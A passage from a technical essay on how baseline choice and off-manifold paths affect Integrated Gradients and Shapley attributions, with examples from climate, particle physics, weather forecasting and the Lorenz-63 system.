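The third baseline, the 2025 map from the same run, gives a smaller total of −0.3 °C. The simulated 2025 has a strong El Niño, so the eastern tropical Pacific is one of the places where the two maps differ most, but neither method highlights it. Mamalakis and colleagues infer that the network has learned to treat El Niño as a natural fluctuation that carries no information about the forced temperature.

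The inference is reasonable for the tropical Pacific, for the same reason as with the high latitudes. A large difference from the baseline and a small attribution imply a small average gradient. But El Niño also changes temperatures elsewhere, including in the North Pacific, which is one of the two regions that stand out. The network's prediction could therefore depend on these distant effects even if it barely depends on the warm water itself.

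The study's numbers give some reason to suspect this. The outputs rise by 2.6 °C between 2022 and the 2070–2100 mean, which is centred on 2085. At a steady pace, that is about 0.12 °C every three years. But the network's output rises by 0.3 °C between 2022 and 2025, and rounding can't explain the difference. Unless the simulated climate warmed unusually fast in those years, the network probably counts some of 2025's natural warmth as forced warming.

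With this baseline, the attributions explain why the network gave 2022 a lower number than 2025. They may not fully explain why 2022 was cooler, because part of the difference between the two numbers may be an error. A better baseline for studying El Niño would be the 2022 map from another run in which an El Niño was under way. Both maps have the same forced temperature, so the attributions should add up to about zero, and any large total would be an error caused by natural fluctuations. Higgs and colleagues list another ensemble member among the baselines that may suit a dynamical system.

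### How closely the two methods agree

The paper shows the Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP maps side by side and describes them as almost identical for all four baselines. It gives no correlation or other measure of the agreement.

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement between the two methods to the simple, nearly linear task. For an exactly linear network, both methods must return wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so the agreement is expected here and doesn't show that they would agree on a strongly nonlinear model. Mamalakis and colleagues also report very similar results with 12 hidden layers instead of two, but they do not show those maps. A deeper network trained on a nearly linear task may well be nearly linear itself.

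The study does show that the baseline mattered far more than the choice between these two methods. The colour scale for the zero baseline has to be five times as wide as for the others, and the pattern on the map changes too. Yet geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline, according to the study.

### Background events in particle physics

Particle physicists search for rare collisions among many ordinary ones, so they have a ready-made comparison. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network to pick out collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks. These collisions are the signal, and the background consists of ten known processes that leave similar traces in the detector. The researchers simulated about a million collisions, or events, and described each one by quantities such as the momenta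 of the particles, the angles between them and the masses of jets, which are narrow sprays of particles.

They give three reasons against an event made of zeros:

- Some features can't be zero, so the baseline may lie outside the data.
- Zero can carry information. An angle that runs from −π to π has a definite direction at 0, and this is no more "absent" than any other angle.
- The all-zero event generally doesn't correspond to a physical object, so nobody can say what the signal is being compared with.

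A single background event is physically possible, but using it as the baseline would hide any feature whose value it happens to share with the signal. For example, H_T, the sum of the sideways momenta in an event, is usually much higher in signal events, so a background event with an unusually high H_T would make H_T look unimportant. The authors therefore drew about 20 events from each of the ten processes and averaged the attributions over the resulting 200 baselines. They then averaged over 5,000 signal events, so the result describes the signal as a class rather than any one collision.

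They tried weighting the baselines so that all ten processes count equally, and also so that each counts in proportion to its cross-section, a measure of how often it occurs. The second weighting is closer to what the collider produces, where two of the ten processes make up the largest part of the background.

H_T ranked first with every baseline, but the ranks of other features changed. The authors expected the momentum of the lepton (an electron or a similar light particle) and the missing energy to rank high, since both tend to be large in signal events, but neither reached the top with the zero baseline. The jet masses were in the top five with the zero baseline and with equal weights, although they hardly separate signal from background. They ranked much lower with cross-section weights.

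A linear model shows why background baselines should have this effect. Suppose a jet mass averages 50 units in both signal and background and has a weight of 0.01. With a zero baseline, its average attribution is 0.5, because the method compares the jet with no jet. With background baselines, its average attribution is 0.01 × (50 − 50) = 0. The jet masses stayed in the top five when the ten processes were weighted equally. This suggests that either the network responds to the masses nonlinearly or their averages differ between the signal and the equal mixture.

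To test the rankings, Bardhan and colleagues retrained the network on only the top k features from each. For k up to about 15, both background rankings gave higher accuracy and a better chance of discovering the signal than the zero ranking. Performance levelled off at around 12 features. Cross-section weights did slightly better than equal weights.

This is good evidence that background baselines are useful for choosing features. It is weaker evidence about the original network, because a retrained network can use a feature well even if the first one barely used it. The authors also ran an ablation test on the attributions and found no clear pattern, which they blame mostly on the many features with overlapping information.

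One weighting is used to ask what distinguishes the signal from ten kinds of background, and the other to ask what distinguishes it from the background that the collider produces. These questions differ even though this network is a classifier, and Mamalakis and colleagues advise that a single uninformative baseline should suffice for classification.

### Zero after standardisation

The three objections apply to zero in physical units, but most networks for physical data receive standardised features, for which zero is the mean, as in the drinks model. Standardising does not change the attributions, even for a nonlinear network, because it divides each feature's distance from the baseline by the standard deviation and multiplies every gradient along the line by the same number. An all-zero baseline in standardised data therefore gives the same attributions as the mean state in degrees or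 pascals, and a user who keeps the default has chosen the mean state, perhaps without noticing.

Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) give a typical example from weather forecasting in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*. Their network uses 21 standardised variables to forecast the weather over France one hour ahead, on a grid of 512 by 640 points. They explain its forecasts of rain around Paris in terms of the west–east wind at the height of the jet stream. One of the methods they compare is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, which they identify with the climatological mean of the training data and call a "neutral atmospheric state".

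A mean baseline is neutral only in the sense that it represents an average input, and the meaning of "average" depends on what the software averages over. Suppose the average temperature is 12 °C over France and −2 °C at a point in the Alps. If the software uses one mean for the whole map, the baseline at the Alpine point is 12 °C, and an ordinary day there looks like a departure of −14 °C. If it uses a separate mean for each point, the same day shows no departure. With a yearly mean, every January day also looks cold, so the attributions partly reflect the season. Higgs and colleagues mention a mean that varies with the day of the year, which would remove this effect.

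A long-term mean also contains no individual storms or fronts, because they pass through different places on different days. For example, if 20 mm of rain falls on one day in ten and the other days are dry, the mean is 2 mm per day, even though no day gets 2 mm of rain.

In Essafouri and colleagues' formula, only the wind map appears to change from the baseline to its actual values, while the other 20 variables keep their values for the day. If so, the baseline is the real atmosphere of a rainy day with an average jet stream inserted. Wind at that height closely follows differences in pressure, so the average wind would not match the day's pressure. The attributions would then explain the difference between the network's rain forecasts with the day's wind and with an average wind, holding the other variables fixed. In a real atmosphere, those variables could not all stay fixed if the wind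 changed.

*GNN-VIEW* also uses the climatological mean of each field as its baseline, in a global model. Its main example is Hurricane Laura, shortly after landfall in August 2020. The model forecast the rain poorly, and the attributions for rain were spread thinly over many fields, with the largest going to pressure patterns and temperatures at higher altitudes. *GNN-VIEW* hypothesizes that the model relies on large-scale circulation instead of the processes that produce rain.

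That may be right, but the baseline limits how much the attributions can explain about the error. They add up to the difference between the forecast and the model's output for an average atmosphere, not the difference between the forecast and the rain that fell. A developer who wants to know why the model missed the rain might learn more from a baseline taken from another storm whose rain the same model forecast correctly.

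*GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining the weather model Aurora, instead uses a smoothed copy of the actual weather as its baseline. This compares the day's weather with the same day without its fine detail. The baseline keeps the season and the large-scale pattern, but broad, even features such as a large area of high pressure get little attribution, as with a blurred baseline for a photograph.

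### Is any baseline wrong?

If different baselines correspond to different scientific questions, as Mamalakis and colleagues hold, one could conclude that no baseline is ever wrong.

For baselines that could occur, the view holds up well. The 2025 map and the 2022 map are both inputs of the kind the network was trained and tested on. One can look up the true forced temperature for each and see whether the network's difference is correct. A user can still pick an unhelpful comparison, but it is a comparison between two states of the climate. (The straight line between them may pass through states that can't occur, which is a separate problem.)

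If the baseline can't occur, even the total attribution loses this support. Take two models that receive only the global mean temperature, T. The first outputs T, and the second outputs T or 12 °C, whichever is larger. Every year in the simulations is warmer than 12 °C, so no test on simulated years could distinguish them. For an input of T = 15.4 °C and a baseline of 14.1 °C, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.3 °C to T in both models. With a baseline of 0 °C, it attributes 15.4 °C to T in the first model and 3.4 °C in the second.

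The difference comes entirely from temperatures below 12 °C, where the data did not constrain either model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about the straight line from a zero baseline. The first part of that line lies outside the data, where the network extrapolates and training has not constrained its gradients.

The climate study's network output about 0 °C for the all-zero map, which is the sensible answer, so it extrapolated more like the first model than the second. But nobody trained it to do so, and a different network with the same test error might not have.

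The attributions still explain why this network predicts 15.4 °C and not 0 °C, and someone who wants to study how a network extrapolates could use such a baseline deliberately. But the attributions don't describe a difference between two possible states of the climate, so they can't support a conclusion about heat stored in the tropics.

The mean state falls between these cases. Each of its values is ordinary, but the combination may be unlike any real state, and Higgs and colleagues warn that this is common when there are many features. For n independent, standardised features with normal distributions, the squared distance from the mean averages n, so with 10,000 features almost all states are between 98 and 102 units from the mean. Neighbouring points on a weather map are strongly correlated, which makes the effective number of features much smaller, but it is still large.

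How much this matters depends on the network. If it is close to linear, like the one in the climate study, its output for the mean map will be close to its average output, and little is lost by using the mean as the baseline. For rain, which depends on thresholds, the two outputs can differ greatly. A forecaster can check by comparing the network's output for the mean map with its average forecast, and then repeating the attribution with a few dozen real days as baselines. If the main regions stay the same, the mean can stand in for those days. Otherwise, the real days are the safer choice, since each is weather the network could have been given.

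## Why can the inputs along the path be physically meaningless?

When the baseline is a real day, both ends of the straight line are weather that can occur, but the inputs between them may still be impossible. Higgs and colleagues warn that a path between two physical states can cross regions without physical meaning, which can introduce unrealistic sensitivities. The size of the effect has to be measured for each network, but we can tell from geometry when the problem can arise.

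A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a filled disc but not a ring. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, so the inputs along its path are guaranteed to be physically possible only if the set of possible states is convex. If the set isn't convex, the path passes through impossible states for some pairs of baseline and input but not others.

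The inputs that satisfy linear laws form a convex set. For example, if the shares of forest, grass and water in each square of a map must be non-negative and add up to 1, the average of two valid maps is also valid. Similarly, large-scale winds away from the equator are roughly proportional to the pressure gradient, so if two weather maps follow this rule, their average does too.

Non-linear laws rarely guarantee that every point on a straight line between two valid inputs is also valid. For example, the equation x² + y² = 1 confines the states to a circle, and a straight line between two points on the circle touches it only at those points. If the law is an inequality, the result depends on which side of the circle is allowed. A line between two points inside the circle stays inside, but a line between two points outside can cross the interior.

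### Humid air and moving storms

Water vapour is an example. Vapour pressure is the part of the air pressure that comes from water vapour, measured in hectopascals (hPa). At each temperature it has a limit, called the saturation vapour pressure, above which vapour condenses into droplets. This limit is 6.1 hPa at 0 °C, about 17 hPa at 15 °C and 42.4 hPa at 30 °C. Relative humidity is the actual vapour pressure as a percentage of the limit.

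Let the baseline be saturated air at 0 °C and the input saturated air at 30 °C.

| Fraction of the line, α | Temperature | Vapour pressure | Relative humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 6.1 hPa | 100% |
| ¼ | 7.5 °C | 15.2 hPa | 146% |
| ½ | 15 °C | 24.3 hPa | 142% |
| ¾ | 22.5 °C | 33.3 hPa | 122% |
| 1 | 30 °C | 42.4 hPa | 100% |

In the real atmosphere, relative humidity seldom exceeds about 101%, because droplets form. Yet every intermediate input in this example is far above 100%. The saturation limit rises faster and faster with temperature, so a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. Even if the relative humidity is only 90% at both ends, it is 128% in the middle.

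Real air masses begin to mix along this line, as when warm breath meets winter air, but the excess vapour condenses and releases heat, which warms the air. Equal amounts of the two air masses would end up at about 19 °C and 22 hPa and contain droplets, rather than at 15 °C and 24.3 hPa.

The result also depends on which variables describe the air. If the network receives relative humidity instead of vapour pressure, the midpoint is 15 °C and 100% humidity, which is physically possible. A better choice of variables can therefore avoid the problem when it comes from a single non-linear law.

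Spatial patterns are harder to repair this way. Suppose the baseline map has a storm over Ireland, with a pressure 40 hPa below its surroundings, and the input map has the same storm over Denmark. Halfway along the line, the map has two storms, each 20 hPa deep, whereas a storm that travelled from Ireland to Denmark would be a single storm throughout.

Two weak storms can exist, but the winds in these two would be too weak for their pressure drops. Near the centre of a tight storm, wind speed grows roughly with the square root of the pressure drop, so a storm with half the pressure drop should have about 71% of the wind speed, but the straight-line path gives it 50%.

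The double storm can also affect the attributions. Imagine a network that outputs the depth of the deepest storm on the map. Its output is 40 at both ends of the line but falls to 20 in the middle. Integrated Gradients attributes −20 to the pressure drop over Ireland and +20 to the one over Denmark. These numbers describe a storm that weakens and another that grows, although neither event happens when one storm moves. (Language models have a comparable problem, because the point halfway between two words' vectors usually belongs to no word.)

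### Two networks that agree on all the data

Even a well-trained network may not behave sensibly at such inputs, because the data don't constrain it there. Likewise, the data didn't constrain the two temperature models below 12 °C, the only range where they differed.

The same problem arises with humid air, even though both the baseline and the input are possible. One network always outputs 0. A second outputs the amount by which the vapour pressure exceeds its saturation value, or 0 if it doesn't. Both output 0 for all air at or below 100% humidity. But the straight line from saturated air at 0 °C to saturated air at 30 °C passes through air above 100% humidity, where the second network's output depends on both vapour pressure and temperature. Integrated Gradients attributes +36.3 hPa to the vapour pressure and −36.3 hPa to the temperature for the second network, and 0 to both for the first.

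Designers often encode the time of year as the cosine and sine of an angle, to avoid a jump between December and January. Every date is then a point on the circle x² + y² = 1. Let the baseline be (1, 0), the start of January, and the input (0, 1), about the start of April. The intermediate inputs are (1 − α, α), for α between 0 and 1. Halfway, at (½, ½), x² + y² is ½ instead of 1, so the point doesn't correspond to any date.

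Now add the term c(x² + y² − 1)² to any network F, where c is a constant. The term is zero on the circle, so no prediction on the data changes. On the straight line, x² + y² − 1 equals −2α(1 − α), and the added term has the partial derivatives

∂/∂x: 4cx(x² + y² − 1) = −8cα(1 − α)²

∂/∂y: 4cy(x² + y² − 1) = −8cα²(1 − α)

Both average −2c/3 over the line. Since x falls by 1 and y rises by 1, the attribution of x shifts by +2c/3 and the attribution of y by −2c/3.

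For the original network, F = y, Integrated Gradients attributes 0 to x and 1 to y. With c = 1.5, it attributes 1 to x and 0 to y, even though the two networks make the same prediction for every date. In both cases the attributions sum to the change in prediction, so checking completeness would not reveal a problem.

The data place no limit on c. Other influences, such as the network's design and any penalty on complicated functions during training, may keep it small. But someone who wanted to hide the role of y could train the network towards a suitable c without losing any accuracy on real dates.

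A path along the circle avoids this shift because both partial derivatives contain the factor x² + y² − 1, which is zero everywhere on the circle.

### Partial derivatives also leave the data

Realistic intermediate inputs are still not enough. If we add c(x² + y² − 1) instead, without the square, the term is still zero on the circle, but its partial derivatives there, 2cx and 2cy, are not both zero.

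On the straight line, the average of 2cx is c and x falls by 1, so the attribution of x shifts by −c. The attribution of y shifts by +c. On the quarter circle (cos θ, sin θ), with θ running from 0 to π/2, the shifts are

x: ∫ 2c cos θ × (−sin θ) dθ = −c

y: ∫ 2c sin θ × cos θ dθ = +c

The attributions are the same as before. Every smooth path gives these values, because the two features don't interact in the added term, cx² + cy² − c. As x goes from 1 to 0, cx² falls by c on any path.

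The problem arises because ∂F/∂x is the rate at which the output changes when x moves and y stays fixed, and from almost any point on the circle, such a step leaves the circle. The data determine how the output changes along the circle, which combines both partial derivatives, but not how much of that change comes from each. Changing the path, the usual remedy for unrealistic intermediate inputs, does not solve this problem.

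*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) proposes that attributions, including those from Integrated Gradients, explain more when they align better with the tangent space of the data manifold. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. On the circle, that is the direction along the curve. The gradient of c(x² + y² − 1) is perpendicular to the tangent space everywhere on the circle, so by this standard it explains nothing.

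*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of path from the choice of how to divide the output among the features along it. The paper proves that, for a given path, only the path-method formula satisfies its axioms, which leaves the choice of path. But one of the axioms makes a feature's attribution depend on the network only through the partial derivative for that feature, multiplied by the rate at which the feature changes along the path. Anyone who objects that partial derivatives involve changing one feature alone, which can move the input away from the data, has a reason to reject this axiom, and the proof depends on it.

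*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of the construction. If d hidden variables determine n features with negligible noise, the features satisfy n − d equations, each of which sets an expression to zero. Adding a multiple of any of these expressions to any of the network's inputs changes the function but not its outputs on the data. Replacing y with y + c(x² + y² − 1) in the network F = y produces the second circle example. There are n(n − d) independent alterations of this kind, which would be about 109 million if 100 hidden variables determined a map of 10,512 temperatures.

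None of these examples breaks Implementation Invariance, because the altered networks' outputs differ off the circle. At (0, 0), for example, the squared term adds c to the output and the other term subtracts c.

One could strengthen the axiom to cover networks whose outputs agree on every input that can occur. But no method could then also satisfy Sensitivity (b) and completeness. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading, and two networks each copy a different sensor. The stronger axiom requires the networks to have the same attributions, while Sensitivity (b) and completeness require (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other.

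### Where along the line attributions accumulate

A strange gradient affects the attribution only in proportion to how much its part of the path contributes. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to collect the gradients from the part of the path where the model's output is still changing. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* whether those gradients dominate the result.

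They split the line at the point where the output has made 90% of its total change and computed the integral separately for each part. By completeness, the attributions from the early part add up to 90% of the total, and those from the late, saturated part add up to 10%. They did this for 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image networks common at the time, using an all-zero baseline and 200 steps.

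| Network | Average position of the split | Size of late attributions relative to early ones | Similarity of late and early attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.47 |

Size here means the sum of the absolute values. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of attributions, so it is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

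For Inception-v3, the late part accounts for a tenth of the sum but is 2.5 times as large in magnitude as the early part, because its positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, as +2c/3 and −2c/3 do in the circle example. The late part was still larger for Inception-v3, and slightly larger for ResNet-50, when Miglani and colleagues moved the split to 99% of the change.

In the saturated part of the path, where the output hardly changes, the gradient doesn't point along the path and so adds noise to the attributions, according to *IG2* (2024), which proposes a different path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also rates gradients from this part as low quality and those from the part where the output rises as high quality.

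*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the running sum of the attributions, in which positive and negative values cancel. Its charts seem to show the opposite, with attributions accumulating at small values of α, but both observations can be true of the same network.

Miglani and colleagues explain the late part's large contribution by its length. Individual gradients are smaller there, but for Inception-v3 the late part covers 72% of the line. Length can't be the whole explanation, since VGG-19 has a ratio of 1.82 even though its two parts are almost equally long. Early gradients may change direction more and so cancel each other in the integral.

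These results complicate the idea that realistic intermediate inputs are better. The pictures are faint near the baseline and almost complete photographs near the input. So most of the size of the attributions came from the more realistic pictures. But the early part alone did better when Miglani and colleagues ranked pixels and removed them. They measured the area between the score curves for removing the lowest-ranked pixels first and the highest-ranked pixels first, where a larger area is better. For Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 with the early part, 0.249 with the whole line and 0.157 with the late part. The early attributions also changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the picture.

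The removal test replaced pixels with zero, the same value as the baseline, which may favour gradients from pictures close to the baseline. The experiment is still evidence that a gradient can be uninformative at a picture that looks almost real.

All these figures are for raw scores. If a user explains a probability p instead, softmax multiplies the raw score's gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, and adds terms from the other classes' scores. This can shrink a confident classifier's gradients late in the path. A network that forecasts temperature or rainfall has no softmax, so nothing comparable shrinks its late gradients.

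Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. For a physical prediction, the same plot would show whether the output changes mainly at states that can't occur. If a rain forecast jumps where the relative humidity is 140%, the attributions depend on a response that no one has tested against observations.

### Shapley values off the manifold

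The same worry appeared earlier in work on Shapley values, where the impossible inputs are easier to see. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues objected that some mixtures of input and baseline features may be very different from anything in the training data, and speculated that this could produce artifacts in the attributions.

In the humid air example, one mixture combines 30 °C with a vapor pressure of 6.1 hPa, which is ordinary dry air at 14% relative humidity. The other combines 0 °C with 42.4 hPa, which gives 695%. The straight line peaks at about 148%, so it avoids the most extreme state. But the 2017 objection still applies, since no network has been trained on air at 148% either.

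Frye and colleagues argue against such mixtures because a network is untrained and potentially "wildly misbehaved" outside its training data, so its outputs there can't support an explanation. To show that this causes errors, they built a task with a known answer. Each of 10,000 artificial cases has 20 features. In 99% of cases, all the features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are close to 0 and the other 15 are close to 1, or the reverse. They trained an isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, which classified every case correctly.

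The correct explanation of an outlier is that its first five features don't fit the rest, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if these features did not have the five largest Shapley values. With the usual mixtures, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had almost no noise, and two thirds at the highest noise level. The mixtures caused these errors because filling in features from a random case often combines values near 0 with values near 1, which creates new outliers.

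The error rates don't carry over to Integrated Gradients, because it requires a gradient and an isolation forest doesn't have one. But a straight-line path would have a similar problem. Halfway between a case of all zeros and a case of all ones, every feature is ½, which is far from all the data, so a good outlier detector should flag that point.

In their second demonstration, Frye and colleagues trained a network on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further, with a penalty whenever switching the recorded sex changed the output. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data and was equally accurate, but the usual Shapley value for sex fell to zero. Other features contain much of the same information, so the network could give nearly the same predictions without using the entry for sex.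 Integrated Gradients would also miss this indirect dependence in a network that ignores the entry completely, because Sensitivity (b) requires an attribution of zero.

Frye and colleagues instead fill in the missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. Two networks that agree on the data then have the same Shapley values. This greatly reduced the errors in the outlier task and gave similar explanations for both networks in the census task.

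This solution requires a second model, trained to fill in realistic values or to predict the average output directly, and errors in that model enter the explanation. Using the raw data instead is fragile. Sundararajan and Najmi found that when they added a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset, all ten features received identical attributions. With the noise, no two patients share an exact value for any feature, so a single feature is enough to identify the patient.

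Explanations restricted to the data may also reveal little about a particular network. Frye and colleagues explained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, that predicts whether people have used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained 1,024 new forests, one for each combination of the ten features, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains matched the Shapley values of the original forest. They present this match as an advantage because it connects the explanation to the information in the data. But a user who wants to know how this forest uses its inputs would instead be seeing a property of the data.

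### When off-manifold gradients are useful

The best reply to Frye and colleagues is that off-manifold gradients accurately describe the network's behavior. The output of the network with the term 1.5(x² + y² − 1)² does depend on x as the attributions indicate. If two networks differ on any input, even one off the manifold, a method that explains networks may reasonably give them different explanations.

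If the first of two identical sensors breaks and shows 0 while the second still shows 1, the output of the network that returns x₁ falls to 0 and the output of the network that returns x₂ doesn't change. Their attributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) correctly distinguish the two networks. An explanation restricted to past data could not distinguish them, because the sensors always agreed in that data.

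*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether to respect or ignore correlations between features depends on the purpose of the explanation. In one example, a bank's model predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with rankings that ignore correlations, and therefore allow impossible combinations of features, than with rankings that respect them. Applicants want to change the model's output, and changing a feature that the model doesn't use won't do that.

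In the second example, biologists want to find the genes that affect the response to a cancer drug, whether or not a model uses them. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The Shapley values that account for correlations identified more of the 40 genes.

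The distinction is sound, but the loan experiment is weak evidence for trusting a network off the data manifold. The bank's model was a logistic regression, which is linear before its last step. Setting feature i to its average changes the raw output by exactly wᵢ(xᵢ − the mean of xᵢ). This is also the formula for the Shapley value that ignores correlations, so the ranking based on that value was almost certain to win. A linear model also has the same gradient everywhere, so it can't fail off the manifold in the way Frye and colleagues fear.

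*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers, when the goal is only to reconstruct a model's decision boundary. Users and regulators may also want to know how a deployed model handles hypothetical cases. When the goal is to explain the system that the model describes, the paper favors realistic data, to avoid penalizing the model for failing to extrapolate.

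A gradient at a physically meaningless input can accurately describe the network without being relevant to the user's question. Integrated Gradients still averages it with the other gradients along the line into one number per feature. The network's response to air at 142% humidity, for example, doesn't help a scientist understand why one day was wetter than another, but the attributions include it. A developer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails can instead feed the network that exact input and look at the output directly.

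The reason an input is missing from the data also matters. Weather data from past decades don't include the heatwaves of a warmer climate, but those heatwaves can occur, so a network's gradients for them are worth studying before anyone relies on its forecasts. Air at 142% relative humidity is missing because the vapour condenses before reaching that level, as it still will in a warmer climate.

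## How does the method perform on a chaotic system whose equations are known?

For most physical predictions, nobody knows the correct attribution, so it is hard to tell whether a strange result comes from the network or the method. In an August 2026 preprint, Higgs and colleagues trained a network to imitate the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known, and compared the network's attributions with values computed from those equations.

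### The system and the network

Edward Lorenz published the system in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below. Three numbers describe its state, and they change according to

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

Higgs and colleagues use Lorenz's original constants, σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. *A Statistical Mechanical Approach for the Parametrization of the Coupling* (2018) explains that x is proportional to the strength of the circulation and y to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid. The third variable, z, measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Warm fluid is rising when x and y have the same sign, according to PlanetMath's *Lorenz Equations*.

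Over time, the state settles onto a thin, butterfly-shaped set called the attractor. It circles in one of the two lobes and switches to the other at irregular intervals. The system is chaotic, so small differences between two starting states eventually grow large, at a rate that depends on their position. A small change to a starting state on a lobe barely alters a short forecast, but near the centre, where x and y are close to zero, a small change in either can send the state to the other lobe.

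The network is an emulator, meaning that it imitates a physical model. It receives the state at one moment and forecasts the state 0.25 time units later. It has three hidden layers, with 128, 64 and 64 neurons, and was trained on data from a simulation of 200,000 steps. On held-out data from the same simulation, it reached an R² of 0.9999, accounting for 99.99% of the variance.

### Attributions computed from the equations

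The comparison relies on the tangent-linear model, which gives the exact linear response of the forecast to small changes in the starting state. To derive it, one adds small changes δx, δy and δz to the variables and drops all products of two small changes:

dδx/dt = σ(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (ρ − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − βδz

Solving these equations alongside the original ones gives nine derivatives, one for each pair of input and output. At the state (0, 0, 23.5), for example, raising y by 0.01 raises the forecast of x by about 0.019 and the forecast of y by about 0.033. Raising x by the same amount has about half the effect. Neither affects the forecast of z, which responds only to z itself and changes by about 0.005 when z rises by 0.01.

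Higgs and colleagues replaced the network's gradients with these derivatives in the formulas of existing explanation methods. The results depend only on the equations and serve as references for what each method should return.

| Reference | How it uses the derivatives | Matching methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear | Takes them at the input | Plain gradient |
| State-weighted | Multiplies them by the input values | Input×Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation |
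| Path-integrated | Averages them along the straight line from the baseline and multiplies by the distance | Integrated Gradients, Shapley value |

The tangent-linear model is a standard tool in weather forecasting. Higgs and colleagues believe the other two references are new, and don't claim that any of the three is the only correct explanation.

### How well the attributions agree

The experiment compared seven methods with each reference at 500 states on the attractor. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value used the mean state as the baseline. Sign agreement is the share of values with the same sign as the reference, excluding the smallest quarter of the reference values. Magnitude correlation compares the sizes of the values, ignoring their signs.

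| Measure | Method and reference match | Method and reference don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Magnitude correlation | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The magnitude range for matching pairs leaves out one rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes on only positive contributions and scored lower.

Low scores in the right-hand column don't mean a method failed, because the references themselves differ in the same way. Plain gradients are largest near the centre of the attractor, where forecasts are most sensitive. Integrated Gradients gives all three variables little importance there, because x and y are close to their baseline values of zero.

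The sign agreement for mismatched pairs, 0.65 to 0.76, is higher than the 0.5 expected by chance. Higgs and colleagues attribute this to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the sign of each derivative. That can only be part of the explanation, because some terms in the tangent-linear model, such as yδx, change sign between the lobes, and multiplying a derivative by a negative input also reverses its sign.

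Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value gave similar attributions with the mean baseline. Both ranked y as the most important input, mainly because of its effect on the forecast of z. With three inputs, the exact Shapley value requires only eight combinations of input and baseline values, so sampling error can't explain any differences between the two methods.

### Better forecasts, less realistic attributions

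Higgs and colleagues also asked where on the attractor the agreement was best. They measured how unevenly the system stretches small changes by dividing its strongest response by its weakest. At (0, 0, 23.5), over 0.25 time units, a small change grows about 4.3 times in the most sensitive direction and shrinks to about 0.015 of its size in the least sensitive direction, a ratio of almost 300.

For six of the seven methods, the attributions' error against their matching reference fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80. The network's forecast error rose with the ratio (rank correlation 0.23). The attributions therefore tended to agree least with the physics on the stable lobes, where the forecasts were best.

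Higgs and colleagues argue that errors grow slowly on the lobes, so a network can forecast well there even if its sensitivities are wrong. The shape of the attractor may contribute. Each lobe is a thin sheet, and training data on it determine how the forecast changes along the sheet but not across it.

Close agreement near the centre is weaker evidence that the network learned the dynamics than close agreement on a lobe. The error measure is based on the angle between the network's values and the reference values, so if one response is far stronger than the others, a network that captures only that response will score well. On a lobe, the responses are more equal, so the network has to get several right. The measure may therefore account for part of the better agreement near the centre.

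The link between forecast error and the stretching ratio is also fairly weak. The results still support Higgs and colleagues' practical warning that accurate forecasts are not evidence of realistic attributions. Nobody has yet tested whether operational weather models show the same pattern.

### Replacing the mean baseline with an extreme state

The mean baseline treats the two lobes almost alike because the equations are symmetric. UC Santa Cruz's course note *Lorenz equations* points out that they stay the same if x and y both change sign. The mean state lies on the axis of this symmetry, halfway between the lobes.

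Higgs and colleagues repeated the Integrated Gradients calculation on the same network with a baseline at the far edge of the left lobe. The method now assigned almost no importance to any input for states near that edge. Importance grew towards the centre and the right lobe, where the distances from the baseline are largest.

For the Shapley value, they also tried using as baselines a set of real states close to the one being explained. The result resembled the plain gradient, with high importance for x and y near the centre. This is expected, because comparing a state with its close neighbours is much like measuring how the forecast responds to small changes.

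### Why the mean state is not neutral

The symmetry also means that the long-run averages of x and y are zero. The average of z is about 23.5, so the mean state is near (0, 0, 23.5). If x and y are both zero, the first two equations keep them at zero, and the third becomes dz/dt = −βz. The solution is

z(t) = z(0) × exp(−βt)

For a lead time of 0.25, the exponential is exp(−2/3), or about 0.513. Under the equations, z therefore falls from 23.5 to about 12.1.

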